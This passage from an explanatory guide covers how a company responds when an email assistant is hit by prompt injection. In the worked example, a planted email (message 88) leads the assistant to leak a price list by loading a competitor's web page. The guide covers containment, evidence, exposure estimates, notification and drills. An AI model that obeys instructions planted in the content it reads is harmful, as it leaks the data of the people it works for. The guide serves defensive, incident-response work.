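The customer has to decide which data to connect, who may use the agent and which functions to switch on, because only the customer knows what its files are worth. The supplier has to secure its own servers, repair flaws and keep each customer's data separate. The supplier also controls most of the evidence, and if it keeps logs for only 30 days, they will be of little help with a leak discovered after 60. The customer should therefore ask for a trace that includes tool arguments and destinations, a way to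 copy the records into its own systems, and a promise to preserve them on request.

The customer also needs advance notice of new models, tools and default settings, and a current list of the other companies that receive its prompts. The thefts at OpenRouter's providers showed that a customer may not know where its text goes.

Agreeing when a supplier must report a flaw is harder. UK data protection law requires a supplier that handles personal data for a customer to report a breach of that data without undue delay. A flaw with no known victim isn't a breach, and neither is a gap in an audit log, so Microsoft could repair the gap in Copilot's log without planning to notify customers. Suppliers can fairly object that notices about every repaired flaw would bury the important ones. A workable clause would require notice of any flaw that could have exposed the customer's data or left its records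 incomplete, even if the customer has no fix to install. The notice would give the dates affected.

A small company can't rewrite a large supplier's standard contract, but it can compare products on these points, keep risky functions turned off and send the agent's traffic through its own proxy where the product allows it.

### Stop the agent and keep the evidence

Suppose an analyst sees an alert at 11:40 about run 4471, in which the email assistant loaded a page on an unfamiliar site just after opening the price list. The analyst writes down the time, because legal deadlines may start then, and calls the assistant's owner.

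AI Investigations, a practitioner's playbook from June 2026, recommends revoking the agent's credentials at the services it uses, then suspending the program without closing it. Revoking the credentials stops further access to mail and files even if the program keeps running. Suspending the program preserves the text in its memory, which closing it could erase. If the agent runs on the supplier's servers, the company can only disable it and ask the supplier to preserve the session.

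The company has to cancel the assistant's own OAuth grant, because changing the employee's password may leave the grant in place. It should also replace any password or key that appeared in text the assistant read. The company needs to block the web tool separately, because loading a public page may not require credentials.

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests disabling an agent's tools or switching to read-only ones. Read-only tools would stop an agent from deleting records, but they wouldn't have stopped this leak, because the assistant sent the prices out by reading a web page.

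How much the company should shut down after a leak depends on how much it can find out about what happened. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company that can't establish the scope of an incident may shut down far more than it needs to. With good traces, the company could suspend just one assistant or function, but otherwise it may have to suspend every agent that reads outside mail until it knows more.

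Evidence disappears at different speeds, so AI Investigations recommends saving the live session first, then the program's memory, local files, the model provider's logs and the tools' records. The company should also suspend automatic deletion. An injected instruction in the assistant's stored notes could affect later runs, so the company should clear the notes after copying them. Investigators shouldn't ask the assistant why it loaded the page, because its answer would add new text to the record and could influence what they look for.

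### Find the source and every agent that read it

The trace leads from the web request back to message 88. An administrator should remove the message from every mailbox and search index but keep a sealed copy, including its headers and hidden text. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) treats the wording of a prompt as evidence of compromise, like a suspicious file or network address. The administrator should also search for the sender and the destination site, because the attacker may have sent other versions of the message.

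Analysts then look for every run in which any agent retrieved the message. They also have to look for its text in forwarded emails, summaries that one agent passed to another, and stored notes. An agent that read only a summary won't have message 88 in its trace.

Sometimes there is no injected source. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) notes that agent incidents often have no attacker, and that identifying the type of incident takes longer than stopping it. The company should estimate the exposure without waiting for that answer, because the price list has leaked whether the cause was an outsider or the model's own error.

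### Estimate what leaked

Suppose 40 employees received message 88 and the assistant retrieved it in 12 runs. Eight of these runs have complete traces, which show that two runs sent private data to the competitor's site. The other four have no usable trace, so the company has two confirmed leaks and possibly up to four more. If those four runs leaked at the same rate as the other eight, about one of them would have leaked data, for a total of about three leaks. But that is a guess, because whatever stopped the logging may also have made those runs different.

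For each run, the best surviving record determines what the company has to assume.

| Best record available | What may have leaked |
|---|---|
| The full content of the outgoing calls | The text in those calls |
| The destination and volume only | Anything the agent had read, in full or summarised, up to that volume |
| A list of what the agent read | Everything on the list |
| The account's permissions only | Everything the account could open while the agent was active |

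The file server's audit log can narrow the last case if the company has reason to believe the log is complete. The supplier may also have logs. TrustAtlas' *AI Incident Response Runbook* advises saving these before they expire and asking the supplier to confirm what data it received and whether it kept any.

### Decide whom to notify

Zenity's *AI Incident Response* distinguishes between blocked attempts, incidents, and breaches that may require notification. For a blocked attempt, the team checks that no tool call followed. For a breach, it looks for destination logs confirming that sensitive data left. In the price-list case, the company may never get that confirmation, because the most direct proof of receipt is on the competitor's server. If it waited for that proof, it could miss a legal deadline.

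In the UK, a company must report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The company can supply details in stages, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Other countries and industries have their own deadlines, so a company should list in advance the laws that apply to it.

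A price list may contain no personal data, in which case this duty wouldn't apply. A contract with a customer might still require notice if the list reveals that customer's confidential terms. The four runs without traces could matter more, because an employee's mailbox almost certainly contains personal data. The legal team needs to know the range of possible exposure and the reasons for it, and it should record its decision even if it decides not to notify anyone.

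### Rehearse the response

Few companies have a documented plan for responding to a successful prompt injection against an assistant in use, according to Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues in *When the Playbook Breaks*. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends exercises and a clear division of roles in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). In its example, an AI engineer takes a model offline and an incident commander is accountable for that step, while the legal team is accountable for what the company tells outsiders.

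A tabletop discussion can reveal that two people each think the other has the authority to stop the assistant, but not that the stop button is broken. To test the button, the company can plant a harmless instruction and a canary in a test copy of the system, let the assistant send the canary to a server the company controls, and give the response team only the first alert.

The exercise should continue after someone stops the assistant, since Kovrr expects a competent team to contain an incident within minutes. The team should then find the planted email, list the other runs that retrieved it, estimate the exposure and draft a notice to the regulator. Because the organisers know the answers, they can time each step and identify what the team missed. In a second round, they can withhold a day of traces, make the assistant's owner unavailable and have the team call the supplier's real emergency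 contact on a Friday evening.
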